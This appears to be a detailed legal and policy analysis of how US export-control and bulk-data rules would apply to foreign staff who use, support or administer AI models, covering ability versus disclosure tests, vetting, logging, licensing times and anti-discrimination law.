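At the help desk, she sees names, error codes, payment records and the number of requests a customer has sent. None of this reveals how the model works or what it answered. Some support tools also have a button that shows the product exactly as the customer sees it, including past conversations. Under an ability test the button alone gives her access, while under a disclosure test nothing changes until she presses it. (If she resets a foreign customer's password, the rules on handing over credentials may also matter.)

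Screen sharing works like the escort arrangement, with the customer at the keyboard instead of an escort. Suppose a customer complains that the model garbles tables, and a foreign support engineer dictates a prompt to test it. The prompt comes from the customer's account, but the engineer chose it and reads the answer. A control on use of the model would have to treat her as a user, or any foreign person could evade it by dictating prompts to an American. If she only watches while the customer repeats his own prompt, she is more like a log reader, and a control on use doesn't suit her case well.

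She may also see things unrelated to the fault. If the customer has an unpublished chip design open in another window, he may release controlled technology to her by sharing his screen. He would be the obvious person for BIS to hold responsible, since he chose what to show. Her employer would face more legal risk if she had asked him to open the design.

The on-call engineer deals with failures, often at night. When she restarts a server, she learns only that the service is running again. But on-call staff often hold emergency permissions, because there may be nobody awake to approve a request, and these might let her copy the weights or search the server's memory. Of the three jobs, hers may therefore give the most access under an ability test and the least under a disclosure test.

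Small additions to the restart can change that. A crash report may include parts of customers' prompts or the model's answers. If she types a short prompt to check that the model is working, she has used it. She may also rely on unpublished instructions for running and repairing the system. These can be "technology" under the EAR, but whether showing them to her needs a licence depends on how BIS classifies them.

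Her employer could take away her permissions and have an American colleague enter the commands. That would help under an ability test, as long as the colleague understood the commands well enough to refuse them. It would help little under a disclosure test if he shared his screen, because she would see much the same information as before.

### What the usual technical limits prove

Companies limit what support staff can reach mainly to protect customers' privacy and security. These limits can also serve as evidence in an export case, but they prove different things.

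Some systems block support staff from a customer's data until the customer approves a particular request. The approval record shows when permission began, what it covered and who gave it. It is good evidence that the customer agreed to let someone look, and it helps the developer argue that the customer made the disclosure, but it does not show that anyone looked. It also does not show that the customer knew the support engineer's location or nationality, unless the request included those facts. Microsoft's security plan had the same gap, because the phrase "non-screened personnel" did not give the engineers' nationality or location.

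Time-limited permissions expire automatically, perhaps after two hours. Under an ability test, they reduce the engineer's access from the whole period of her employment to a few short windows. Under a disclosure test, they prove little on their own, since two hours is plenty of time to read or copy a file, but an investigator can use them to identify which hours to examine. Time limits are much less useful if the engineer can renew the permission herself.

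Redaction is stronger evidence under a disclosure test, because nobody can disclose removed text to the engineer. The software has to remove the material before it reaches her computer. If it only hides the words on her screen while her browser holds the full conversation, she could still recover them. Redaction tools commonly look for names, card numbers and other personal details, so they could also miss an explanation of how to build a missile component. A regulator would need to know what the tool searches for and how often it fails.

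Using only US persons for support is the simplest way to avoid deemed exports, because no foreign person receives anything. The developer still has to check each person's legal status and control where they work, since even a US citizen may export a file by opening it abroad.

The escort programme showed that a list of the US persons at the keyboards is incomplete evidence of who has access. InfusionPoints tells cloud companies to trace access through shared support queues, outside suppliers, automation and emergency procedures, since any of these can involve people who aren't on the official access list. A developer would also have to trace access through the specialist an American support agent calls when she can't solve a problem. If that specialist is in Toronto and the agent pastes a customer's conversation into a chat message to him, she has sent its contents to Canada, even though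 he has never logged in to the support system.

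## Administrators who control access without using the model: the Justice Department's data rule

Administrators can do their whole job without sending a prompt, reading an answer or seeing any weights. The EAR's disclosure test therefore doesn't cover most of them, and BIS has not defined access in a way that would. The US Justice Department's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) has such a definition, but for personal data. The rule took effect on 8 April 2025 as Part 202 of Title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

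The rule governs data, not AI models. It can apply directly to a model's admin console if the console or the logs behind it hold large amounts of personal data about Americans. Otherwise, it applies only by analogy.

### Whose access the rule restricts

The department issued the rule under IEEPA, the sanctions statute, to carry out an executive order of February 2024. *Data Security*, the Department of Justice's overview of the programme, describes its restrictions as "effectively export controls". The restrictions cover six kinds of sensitive data, including health records, bank records and precise locations, once a collection is large enough. The threshold is more than 100 people for human genomic data, more than 10,000 for health or financial data, and more than 100,000 for linked identifiers, such as a name joined to an email address and an internet address. Some data connected with the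 government has no minimum size.

The restrictions apply to dealings with six countries (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) and with "covered persons". Covered persons are mainly companies based in those countries or at least half owned by owners there, foreigners who work for such companies or for the six governments, and foreigners who live mainly in one of the six. A US company generally may not sell covered persons the data. It may give them access through a job, a supplier contract or an investment only if it meets specified security requirements. The department calls these arrangements "restricted transactions".

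Anyone inside the United States counts as a US person under this rule, unless the Attorney General has designated them. The rule therefore normally does not cover a Chinese citizen who works in California, although the EAR treats him as a foreign person unless he has a green card or protected status. The rule does not cover the Canadian engineer either.

### An ability test

The Department of Justice defines access as "logical or physical access", including the ability to read, copy, edit, decrypt or release data, in any form and through any kind of system. The definition also includes the ability to "affect" data or "alter the state of" it, so someone who can delete a database has access to it even if they can't open it.

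Several of the department's examples involve people much like administrators. In one, a US financial company hires a data scientist who lives in a country of concern and whose administrator rights would let him download customers' records in bulk. His employment is a restricted transaction even if he never downloads anything. In another, a wealth-management firm appoints a director who lives in such a country. He doesn't need the clients' data and normally couldn't see it, but the rule still covers his appointment because he could get the data by pressing the staff or changing company policy. An investor with real influence over a company has access even if the investment contract forbids it.

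The rule's concept of access has a limit. In the department's example, a US company's branch in a country of concern can reach bulk data and hires a local firm to clean its offices. The department says the cleaners' services do not "involve access to" the data, even though they work in the same building as people who can open it. Apparently the ability to reach the data has to come from the person's role, and a chance to look at somebody's screen doesn't count. The department draws the line between the two only through examples.

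In one of the rule's examples, the US subsidiary of a company in a country of concern trains a chatbot on Americans' health records, and the chatbot can reproduce those records when prompted in the right way. The subsidiary sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent. This is a prohibited sale of data, even if nobody has extracted any records, because the subsidiary knew or should have known that subscribers could use the chatbot to get them. The department accepts that licensing a chatbot does not necessarily involve access to data, but this license does because the chatbot can reveal the records. BIS, by contrast, has said that potential access is not a release. If BIS treated controlled technology as the department treats health records, a subscription to any model that could produce such technology might count as access to it, and a control on the model's outputs would also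 restrict who could use the model.

### Why the department chose it

The executive order told the department to deal with transactions that "may enable" access, which suggests an ability test. The rule also applies when a company signs a contract or hires someone, before anyone has opened a file, so under a disclosure test there would be nothing to regulate at that point. The department also worried that foreign intelligence services might make an employee use an ability he had never meant to use.

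IEEPA allowed the department to adopt this definition because the statute covers dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. BIS works under a statute focused on exports, so it could not simply copy the definition into the EAR.

### What commenters objected to

One commenter wanted the Department of Justice to distinguish access from export, so that researchers could analyse data remotely in a protected system without being able to take it away, perhaps after signing a statement about how they would use it. The department refused. It views access by a country of concern as "synonymous with the export of such data", and doubted that a signed statement would stop an intelligence service.

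That answer is good for signed statements, since a spy can break a promise, but weaker for protected systems, because a system that returns only averages may never give him an individual record. The department partly conceded this by saying that such measures could form part of a company's compliance programme. It also pointed out that the rule doesn't cover research partnerships in which nobody pays or receives anything of value for the data.

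Another commenter pointed out that the draft was circular. A company may hire a covered person for a restricted job if its security measures keep that person from accessing the data. But if the measures work, the person has no access, so the job would stop being a restricted transaction and the company would no longer have to maintain the measures. The department fixed this by adding a sentence to the definition of access. A company deciding whether a transaction is covered must now assess access "without regard for" the effect of the security requirements.

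### How restricted transactions can go ahead

Under the rule, a company therefore first considers what the person could reach without the required protections. If that includes bulk data, the company may go ahead with a restricted transaction only after putting the protections in place.

*Security Requirements for Restricted Transactions* (2025), from the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, requires a company to use multifactor login, or passwords of at least 15 characters where that isn't feasible. The company must promptly cancel credentials when someone leaves or changes jobs, and keep access logs for at least 12 months. It must also protect the data itself through some combination of masking, encryption, access controls and methods of computing on data without revealing it. The combination must "fully and effectively" prevent covered persons from reaching data that they could read, decrypt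 with common technology or link to individuals.

A covered person can thus work in IT support at a company with bulk financial records, as long as the company meets CISA's requirements. The arrangement is prohibited if the company instead uses other controls that it thinks are just as good. For human genomic data, the arrangement is prohibited even if the company meets the requirements. In one of the department's examples, a cloud provider's IT staff in a country of concern can access a clinic's genomic data only in encrypted form, but employing them is still prohibited. The EAR are more lenient about technology that stays encrypted from end to end.

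CISA is particularly strict about encryption keys. Covered persons may not have access to them, and the systems that store them must meet the same system-level requirements as those that hold the data. The rule therefore applies to someone who manages keys even if he never uses the database. But an ordinary workstation that could display bulk personal data, but normally handles single records, is not a covered system unless the data is government-related. This exception fits poorly with a test based purely on the ability to access data.

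### What changed in 2026

The definition appears unchanged since 2025. The department's overview lists only one amendment to the rule, a correction from April 2025, and the eCFR still listed section 202.201, "Access", in July 2026.

Some companies with restricted transactions had to start filing annual reports on 1 March 2026, according to National Law Review's *The DOJ’s Bulk Sensitive Data Rule*. National Law Review's *Looming Class Action Litigation Risk and DOJ’s Bulk Sensitive Data Transfer Rule* explains that private plaintiffs have begun to cite breaches of the rule in privacy class actions, although it gives them no right to sue under it. The government can seek civil penalties of $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and prison sentences of up to 20 years for wilful violations.

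### What a console administrator can do

Business consoles for hosted models divide powers among roles differently, and one person may hold several roles. Classifying the powers is therefore safer than classifying the job titles.

| Power | Does it let the administrator use the model? | Does it let others use the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Add users and set their roles | Yes, if he can change his own role | Yes |
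| Issue API keys | Yes, if the console shows him the key | Yes, once they have the key |
| Switch a model on | Only if his account can already send prompts | Yes, if their accounts can |
| Change how long logs are kept | No | No |
| See usage and bills | No | No |
| Export conversations | No, but he can read the answers | No |

The three powers at the top of the table matter most to a control on use. An administrator who switches on a restricted model for a department of 400 people does more to spread its use than any one of them, even if he never tries it himself. He has received nothing under the disclosure test. Whether he helped cause a violation depends on what the others do and what he knew about them.

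The power to set how long logs are kept would count as access to them under the Justice Department's definition, even though it doesn't involve using the model. An administrator who cuts the retention period from 30 days to none deletes the stored conversations, which alters their state, though he may not be able to read them. He may also destroy the evidence of which conversations a foreign colleague opened.

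Usage and billing pages are the least sensitive for export purposes. They show how many requests each team sent and what they cost, which reveals almost nothing about how the model works. However, someone who can stop the payments can cut off everyone's access, and so can "affect" the service. If a rule on models copied that word from the data rule without limiting it, the rule could cover accounting staff. Exported conversations contain the model's answers, which may occasionally include controlled technology.

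In some cases the data rule would apply to a console directly. If a developer's internal console listed the names, email addresses and internet addresses of 200,000 American customers, hiring someone in Shanghai to run it would be a restricted transaction, regardless of what the console let him do with the model. If a hospital's stored chats contained the health details of 20,000 Americans, employing someone in Shanghai who could only change how long the chats were kept would also be a restricted transaction.

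### Is an API key access information?

An ordinary API key doesn't meet the EAR's definition of "access information", because it doesn't open encrypted technology or software. The developer's server uses the key to identify the customer, then runs the prompt and returns an answer. If the weights are encrypted in storage, the server decrypts them with a different key.

The API key doesn't decrypt the connection that carries the model's answer, though a government lawyer might point out that the connection is encrypted and that the answer could contain controlled technology. The technology wasn't stored on the server in encrypted form either, because the model wrote the answer after the prompt arrived.

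Other API keys let a customer's software fetch stored chats and files. If the stored files are encrypted, include controlled technology and are returned in readable form, the key fits the definition quite well. So does a key to encrypted storage that holds unpublished training code. A company therefore has to check what each of its API keys opens.

Even when a key is access information, the EAR's rule on handing it over applies only if the company knows that an unlicensed release would result. Whether handing over an ordinary API key could result in a release depends on the disputed question of whether using a model is a release. If it isn't, sending prompts with the key isn't one either, though an answer might still contain controlled technology. If it is, as Lutnick apparently assumed in June, the key still isn't access information, but an administrator who gives it to a foreign colleague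 may have helped cause an unlicensed release as soon as the colleague sends a prompt.

If the Justice Department's definition of access applied to models, it would include the colleague as soon as she had the key. The definition is broad, but the department limits liability partly by requiring knowledge, so not everyone with a key is responsible for what happens to the data. In one example, a US cloud provider keeps an emergency decryption key for a customer's files and may use it only when the customer asks. The provider uses the key once, at the customer's request, without learning what kind of data the files contain. If the customer later gives the data to a covered person, the provider has not "knowingly" taken part.

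### The billing administrator who can promote himself

Suppose a Canadian on a work visa manages the AI bills at an American bank in San Francisco. His role lets him see invoices and usage figures but not send prompts. But the bank has few administrators, so someone has also given him permission to change roles, including his own. He could give himself the developer role, create an API key and start using a restricted model within a few minutes.

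| What happens | Ability test | Disclosure test |
|---|---|---|
| He receives permission to change roles | He has access from this point | He has received nothing |
| He makes himself a developer | No change | He has received nothing |
| He creates an API key | No change | He has received a key, but no technology |
| He sends a prompt and reads the answer | No change | He has received an answer, which may contain technology |

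If he never goes beyond the first row, he has access under an ability test but not under a disclosure test. The case for saying he has access is stronger than it was for the wealth manager's director, who would have had to pressure other people, because he needs nobody's help. He may not know that he has this power. Mondaq's *The DOJ Bulk Data Security Program* mentions permissions that people inherit through nested roles and group memberships, which companies find hard to reconstruct for a past date. If the bank put all its finance managers in a group and later gave the group control over roles, he gained access under an ability test without anyone deciding to give it to him.

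The bank could require a colleague to approve any change of role, so that the administrator could no longer promote himself. Under a plain ability test he would then probably not count as having access, unless the approval was a formality. The result is less certain under the Justice Department's version of the test. Access controls are among CISA's security requirements, so the bank might have to ignore the approval step when deciding whether the rule applied to him, and could rely on it only afterwards as a reason to let him keep the job. But if the bank had to ignore every control, the whole staff would have access, and the example of the cleaners suggests the department did not mean that.

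The Canadian engineer's fifth job, running the model developer's own permission system, is harder to fix because, unlike the billing administrator, she needs the power to change roles to do her work. Requirements like CISA's would oblige her employer to keep her from reaching the weights, but she could switch off the controls meant to stop her. Her employer would have to divide the job so that she could not change her own permissions alone, or give it to somebody else.

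The Justice Department could define access broadly because its rule applied to a narrow group of people. Lutnick's first letter covered every foreign person. Under an ability test, that would have included the engineer, the billing administrator and any other foreign employee with a forgotten permission, and Anthropic would have needed a licence for people who had never seen a model's answer.

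## What compliance would require of each group

Defence contractors, chip makers and research universities have long employed foreign staff on projects that involve controlled technology. They manage the risk with a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may reach the technology and under what conditions. In July 2026 Just Security argued that every leading AI developer should have one if its foreign employees might reach controlled information.

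As of early December 2026, no published rule requires a licence for a model's weights or for using a model. A compliance plan written now would mostly cover technology that BIS already controls, such as an unpublished answer about producing a listed pathogen. But Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply with the June letter, which is too little time for a company to find out which of its employees are foreign persons and what each of them can open.

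### What goes into a plan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asks for a plan when a company applies for a licence. Its *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013, list six elements that BIS looks for in the plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. The FAQs give only these headings, so each company has to work out the details.

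At a model developer, information security would take up most of the plan, since it covers permissions on the weights, training code, unreleased models and logs. Physical security still matters because a visitor can read controlled information on a screen. In practice, management commitment means that someone senior can keep an engineer off a project even when its leader wants her on it. Training has to reach people who don't think of themselves as exporters, including anyone who might explain an unpublished method in casual conversation. Self-evaluation would include comparing the permissions people hold with those in the plan, which might reveal that a billing administrator can give himself more permissions.

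A developer that hosts visiting researchers would have to ask who still employs them, as well as what citizenship they hold. BIS gives the example of an Indian citizen who used to work for an organisation on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that face extra licence requirements. His new American employer needs a licence only for technology that would need one for India. If he is instead on sabbatical from that organisation, BIS treats a release to him as a release to the organisation, and the release may need a licence even if the technology isn't controlled for India.

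### How closely to vet each person

Just Security proposes three levels of vetting, depending on how much harm a person's access could cause. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of the government's lists of restricted parties.

People who query unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber abilities, would also have their "substantive contacts" reviewed. The term comes from section 126.18 of the ITAR, which allows certain transfers of military data to employees of other nationalities if the employer screens them. Substantive contacts are regular travel to countries of concern, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial ties there.

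The strictest vetting would apply to the few people who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. For them, a developer could adapt the US government's security clearance guidelines, which cover foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. These employees would fill in a detailed questionnaire, and the company would keep vetting them after they started.

The top level depends on what a person *could* do, whereas the EAR's licence requirements mostly depend on disclosure. Basing the level on ability is sensible because vetting has to happen before anyone opens anything. Because the two tests differ, passing the vetting doesn't replace a licence, and someone who needs no licence may still need vetting.

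The proposal doesn't assign log readers, support staff or administrators to a level, but its logic suggests where they belong. Someone who reads flagged conversations sees much the same material as an evaluator and would be in the middle level. A help-desk worker who sees only account details would be in the lowest. An on-call engineer with emergency permissions, or an administrator who can grant access to the weights, would be in the highest. The Canadian engineer would therefore start in the highest level in her training job, spend two jobs in the middle level, move to the lowest if she worked only at the help desk, and return to the highest when she took over the permission system.

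The contacts review is meant to judge people by their conduct, not their nationality, but a Chinese engineer who phones her parents every week has continuing contact with Chinese nationals. If reviewers count those calls against her, most Chinese employees will fail, and the company will in effect have excluded them by nationality. Reviewers would have to distinguish family calls from contacts that suggest a real risk of diversion.

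### Logging prompts and outputs

Companies in most industries check which files people opened to find out who saw controlled technology, but a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file. Just Security therefore recommends that developers log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. Internal models are often more capable than public ones and have fewer safeguards. The logs would deter misuse, help the company detect violations and give it the records it needs if it decides to report a violation to the government.

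Somebody has to read at least some of the logs. Suppose a French evaluator gets an unpublished explanation of how to produce a toxin. If the answer is logged, she may not be the only person who sees it. A reviewer may open it next week, an auditor next month, and an engineer who maintains the log database at any time. If any of them is a foreign person, the company may have made another unlicensed release while investigating the first. The log also gathers the most dangerous answers in one place, which makes it a good target for theft.

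A developer can reduce the problem by having software review the logs first and a US person open whatever it flags. The developer should also record who opens the logs, as Anthropic does with its stored customer conversations. Keeping the logs for less time would let fewer people see them, but it would also destroy evidence that an employee never received the technology in question. Logging is still worthwhile, as the FLIR case showed.

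### Applying for a deemed export licence

If a foreign employee's job requires controlled technology and no exception applies, the company has to apply for a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) allow one foreign person per application, and BIS sends back any application that names more.

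The company uploads the employee's current passport, visa and work authorisation, along with its technology control plan. Its letter of explanation gives the exact address where the release will happen, describes the technology and its uses, and states what the employee will do with it. BIS warns that "for research purposes" is not a sufficient description. The employee's résumé covers education, jobs, research, publications and military service, and the company must explain any gaps. The application also needs a dollar value, for which BIS accepts one dollar.

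Parts of the application would be hard to complete when the technology is an AI model. BIS asks applicants to identify the technology by its number on the Commerce Control List and "not by trade name", but Lutnick's June letter used the two models' trade names. Applicants must also state in the letter of explanation how the technology will be released, and BIS lists only visual inspection and oral or written exchanges. An applicant seeking permission for an engineer to prompt Fable 5 would have had to describe prompting as one of these.

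BIS's policy is to approve an application if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the applicant accepts the conditions. Normally, the employee certifies in writing that she understands the licence and will not pass the technology on without authorisation. The company reports once a year on her immigration status and employment. The licence is valid only while she has a valid visa and permission to work, and she no longer needs a licence if she gets a green card.

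Because the application describes a particular job, the Canadian engineer's employer could not safely assume that a licence for her training work also covered weapons evaluations. The employer would have to describe both jobs in the first application or apply again when she moved to evaluations.

### How long a licence takes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must decide an application or refer it to the President within 90 calendar days of registering it, according to its *Procedures for processing license applications*. BIS has nine days for its first review, and other agencies then have 30 days to make a recommendation. Disagreements go to interagency committees, and the processing period can pause while BIS waits for the applicant to answer questions.

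The Bureau of Industry and Security took an average of 62 days to process the roughly 30,500 applications it handled in calendar year 2025, compared with 60 days in 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. The average in 2023 was 38 days.

Companies describe much longer waits. CSIS, a Washington research institute, surveyed companies in early 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Of the respondents, 56 per cent reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and a third reported more than 300. Respondents complained of "particularly long delays for deemed exports". But only 31 companies gave substantive answers, about two-thirds of them in the semiconductor industry, and firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. Another industry survey, the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding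 competitiveness with China* (2026), found that some applications had been pending for one to two years.

These figures can be consistent with BIS's average, because an application that has sat untouched for a year does not count toward that average until BIS decides it. Neither BIS nor CSIS gives a separate figure for deemed exports, so an employer should plan for at least two months and perhaps more than six. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog* describes a bill that would direct BIS to decide applications within 90 days, which is close to what the regulations already require.

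Even the official average of 62 days per application is too slow for a sudden order. Lutnick's June requirement lasted 18 days, but if BIS had taken the average time, Anthropic would not have received its first licence until mid-August.

BIS could manage the applications if only employees needed licences. A developer with 200 foreign researchers would add less than one per cent to BIS's yearly total of applications. But if 100,000 foreign persons in the United States needed individual licences to use a model, BIS would need more than three years to process their applications at its 2025 pace.

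### What the employee can do in the meantime

While a licence application is pending, the company must keep the employee away from the technology that needs the licence, but she can keep working on anything else. In June, for example, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could have worked on Claude Opus 4.8, which the letter did not name, but not on controlled technology connected with it.

The company may already have promised this in writing. An employer that petitions for an H-1B worker must state on the immigration form either that it needs no export licence for her or that it will get one before giving her access (Upadhyay, 2026, *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*). If an employer truthfully stated in 2024 that it needed no licence, an is-informed letter could make that answer out of date two years later. Besides removing her access, the employer would then be wise to ask an immigration lawyer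 whether to correct the record.

### Employees from China

Just Security notes that the EAR's licence exceptions let companies release certain technology to nationals of partner countries, but that Chinese nationals have no comparable exception. The exception for cybersecurity items seems to cover deemed exports to them, but it doesn't cover most other controlled technology. A developer would generally need an individual licence for each Chinese employee who had to see that technology.

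BIS has sometimes treated Chinese engineers in the United States more leniently than companies in China. When it restricted advanced chips in October 2022, it excluded certain deemed exports from the new requirements, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. American companies could therefore release some chip technology to Chinese nationals in the United States without the licence they needed to send it to China. BIS could write a similar exclusion into a control on models, much as it did for most employees in the 2025 rule on weights.

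The State Department's policy of refusing ITAR licences for Chinese nationals has limited exceptions. JD Supra's *DOJ Settles with Honda Aircraft on Discrimination Claim Related to Export Controls* notes that the department's guidelines allow some dual and third-country nationals from countries such as China to access ITAR material in certain circumstances. A developer still couldn't count on getting permission, even if an employee's vetting went well.

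### Checking staff without discriminating

Hiring only US citizens as a precaution would be illegal in most cases. Section 1324b of Title 8 of the US Code, part of the Immigration and Nationality Act, restricts discrimination in hiring, firing and recruitment. Carrier Management (2026) explains that the section's ban on discrimination by citizenship or immigration status protects US citizens and certain other workers, while its ban on discrimination by national origin protects everyone with permission to work. Covington's *Achieving Compliance in Hiring Under US Export Control and Anti-Discrimination Laws* (2024) adds that employers must comply with Title VII of the Civil Rights Act.

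The EAR treat a Canadian citizen who was born in China and works in California on a visa as Canadian. If an employer refuses to hire her for a job with EAR-controlled technology because of where she was born, it can't say that the EAR required it. A company with ITAR-controlled data has a stronger reason to ask about her former citizenship, because the ITAR take it into account.

In 2004, General Motors settled charges that it had let foreign staff reach defence data. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* of April 2023 covers two of the company's later practices in checking workers, both of which began by July 2019. The company required new hires with green cards to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment. When it confirmed that non-citizens could work in the United States, it also asked them for specific documents or for more documents than the law required.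 General Motors denied wrongdoing and paid $365,000.

The passport requirement was pointless as well as risky. A green card shows that its holder is not a foreign person under the EAR, so the company had no export reason to ask for her nationality. Only people who are not US persons need to give their nationality for an export check.

General Motors also had to separate its export check from the Form I-9 process, by which every US employer confirms that a new employee may work. The settlement required different contact people for the two processes and separate storage, even where both used the same document. Workers can choose which of the accepted documents to show for the I-9, and many of those documents do not reveal citizenship. A developer that searched its I-9 files to identify foreign staff quickly after an order like the one in June would therefore mix the two processes, and may not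 find the answer.

The Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) tells employers to run an export check only on workers whose positions require controlled items, and to tell those workers why. It also says that neither the EAR nor the ITAR contains hiring requirements. The department is still pursuing discrimination cases of this kind. Its *IER Letters of Resolutions FY 2026* describes an investigation of a Miami manufacturer and distributor that ended in March 2026, when the company agreed to correct incomplete descriptions of who counts as a US person.

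These rules also affect the levels of vetting. If a developer applied the strictest checks to green-card holders but not to citizens in the same job, it would place an extra burden on some US persons because of their immigration status, which the settlement forbade General Motors to do unnecessarily. It would be safer to give everyone who can move the weights the same background review, and this would also improve security, since a US citizen can steal weights too. Export licensing is a separate question and would apply only to the foreign persons in the group.

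A company can avoid choosing between checking too much and checking too little by asking everyone in the relevant jobs the same short question about US-person status, and asking for nationality only when the answer is no. An employer may still think that checking too much is the cheaper mistake. Upadhyay puts the maximum civil penalty under the EAR at roughly $374,000 or more for each violation, and General Motors paid slightly less than that to settle the whole case over its checks on workers.

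### Background reports in California

Most leading AI developers are headquartered in California. An employer there that orders an investigative report on an employee from an outside firm must tell the employee in writing what the inquiry covers, get their written permission and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

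Just Security suggests two ways around this. First, the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about the employee's access. A presidential memorandum from early June 2026 directs security agencies to work with willing AI companies, including by "assisting with personnel vetting". Second, Congress could override the relevant parts of state law for a small set of sensitive jobs.

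Either approach would protect intelligence sources, but the employee would lose the chance to correct a mistake. An agency might confuse her with someone of the same name, and she would know only that she could no longer open the weights. A fair system would need to let her appeal to an official who can see the file. The problem hardly arises for most staff, since checking someone's status and searching public lists don't require a counterintelligence report.

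### Checking customers' nationality

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in one evening. With more time, a developer could ask every user for proof of US-person status. A passport alone would not be enough, because green-card holders are US persons but have foreign passports. Users without US-person status would also have a strong incentive to borrow someone else's account.

Even perfect identity checks would not stop a permitted user from sharing the model's answers. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that a US person can query the model and forward the answers to a foreign national. A control on outputs might cover the forwarding if the answers contained controlled technology, but the developer would have no way to detect it.

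The developer would probably have to rely on business customers to control who uses a restricted model. It could sell the model only to companies that promised to let only US persons use it, and could require their systems to attach a marker to each request showing that the company had checked the person behind it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to map which users and offices can reach a restricted model, including through aliases and fallback settings that may call it without anyone choosing it. It also recommends keeping records of when access stopped and which model replaced the restricted one.

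This could get customers into the same trouble as General Motors. The Justice Department wants export checks only for workers whose jobs require access to controlled items. If a bank builds a restricted model into its bug tracker, almost everyone's job might involve it, and the bank would have to check its whole workforce. It would do better to switch the model off by default and check only the employees who need it.

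A rule based on where companies are headquartered, like the chip rule of November 2026, would avoid most of this work, because information about companies and their owners is far easier to collect than the citizenship of every person who types a prompt.

### Duties by group

The table lists what a US developer would have to do about foreign persons in each group. The weights column applies if BIS brings back a control like the one it repealed in November, but without the exemption for employees. The use column applies if BIS gains, or successfully asserts, the power to treat prompting a model as a release. The outputs column covers only answers that contain controlled technology, and "licence" there means a licence where the person's nationality requires one and no exception applies.

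"Law" marks a duty, or the absence of one, that follows from the current text of the EAR once the thing in that column is controlled. "Inference" marks a precaution or a reading that no agency has confirmed. Every entry in the use column is an inference because no published rule defines use of a model as a release. Every entry about logging is also an inference, because the EAR's definition of a release does not require logs, though a company may need them as evidence.

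| Foreign persons who are | Control on weights | Control on use | Control on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | License before they open the weights, and block them until then (law). Do the same if they only load the weights unseen (inference) | License before they prompt the model, and block them until then (inference) | License before the company shows them a controlled answer (law). Log their prompts and the answers (inference) |
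| Evaluators | Leave alone if they only prompt (law) | License before they prompt or start an automated test (inference) | License before tests designed to produce controlled answers, and log the results (inference) |
| Log readers | Leave alone (law) | Leave alone, but block them from rerunning prompts (inference) | License before they open a conversation known to contain controlled technology (law). Have a US person look first at flagged ones (inference) |
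| Support staff | Leave alone at the help desk (law). Log emergency permissions on servers that hold weights (inference) | Block them from prompting, including through a customer who types for them (inference) | Leave alone if they see only account details (law). Block or redact conversations unless the job needs them (inference) |
| Administrators | License before giving them a decryption key that the company knows they will use to read the weights (law). Block them from changing their own permissions alone (inference) | Leave alone for account work, block self-granted use, and log new keys and model settings (inference) | Leave alone if they see only settings and bills (law). Block or log exports of conversations (inference) |
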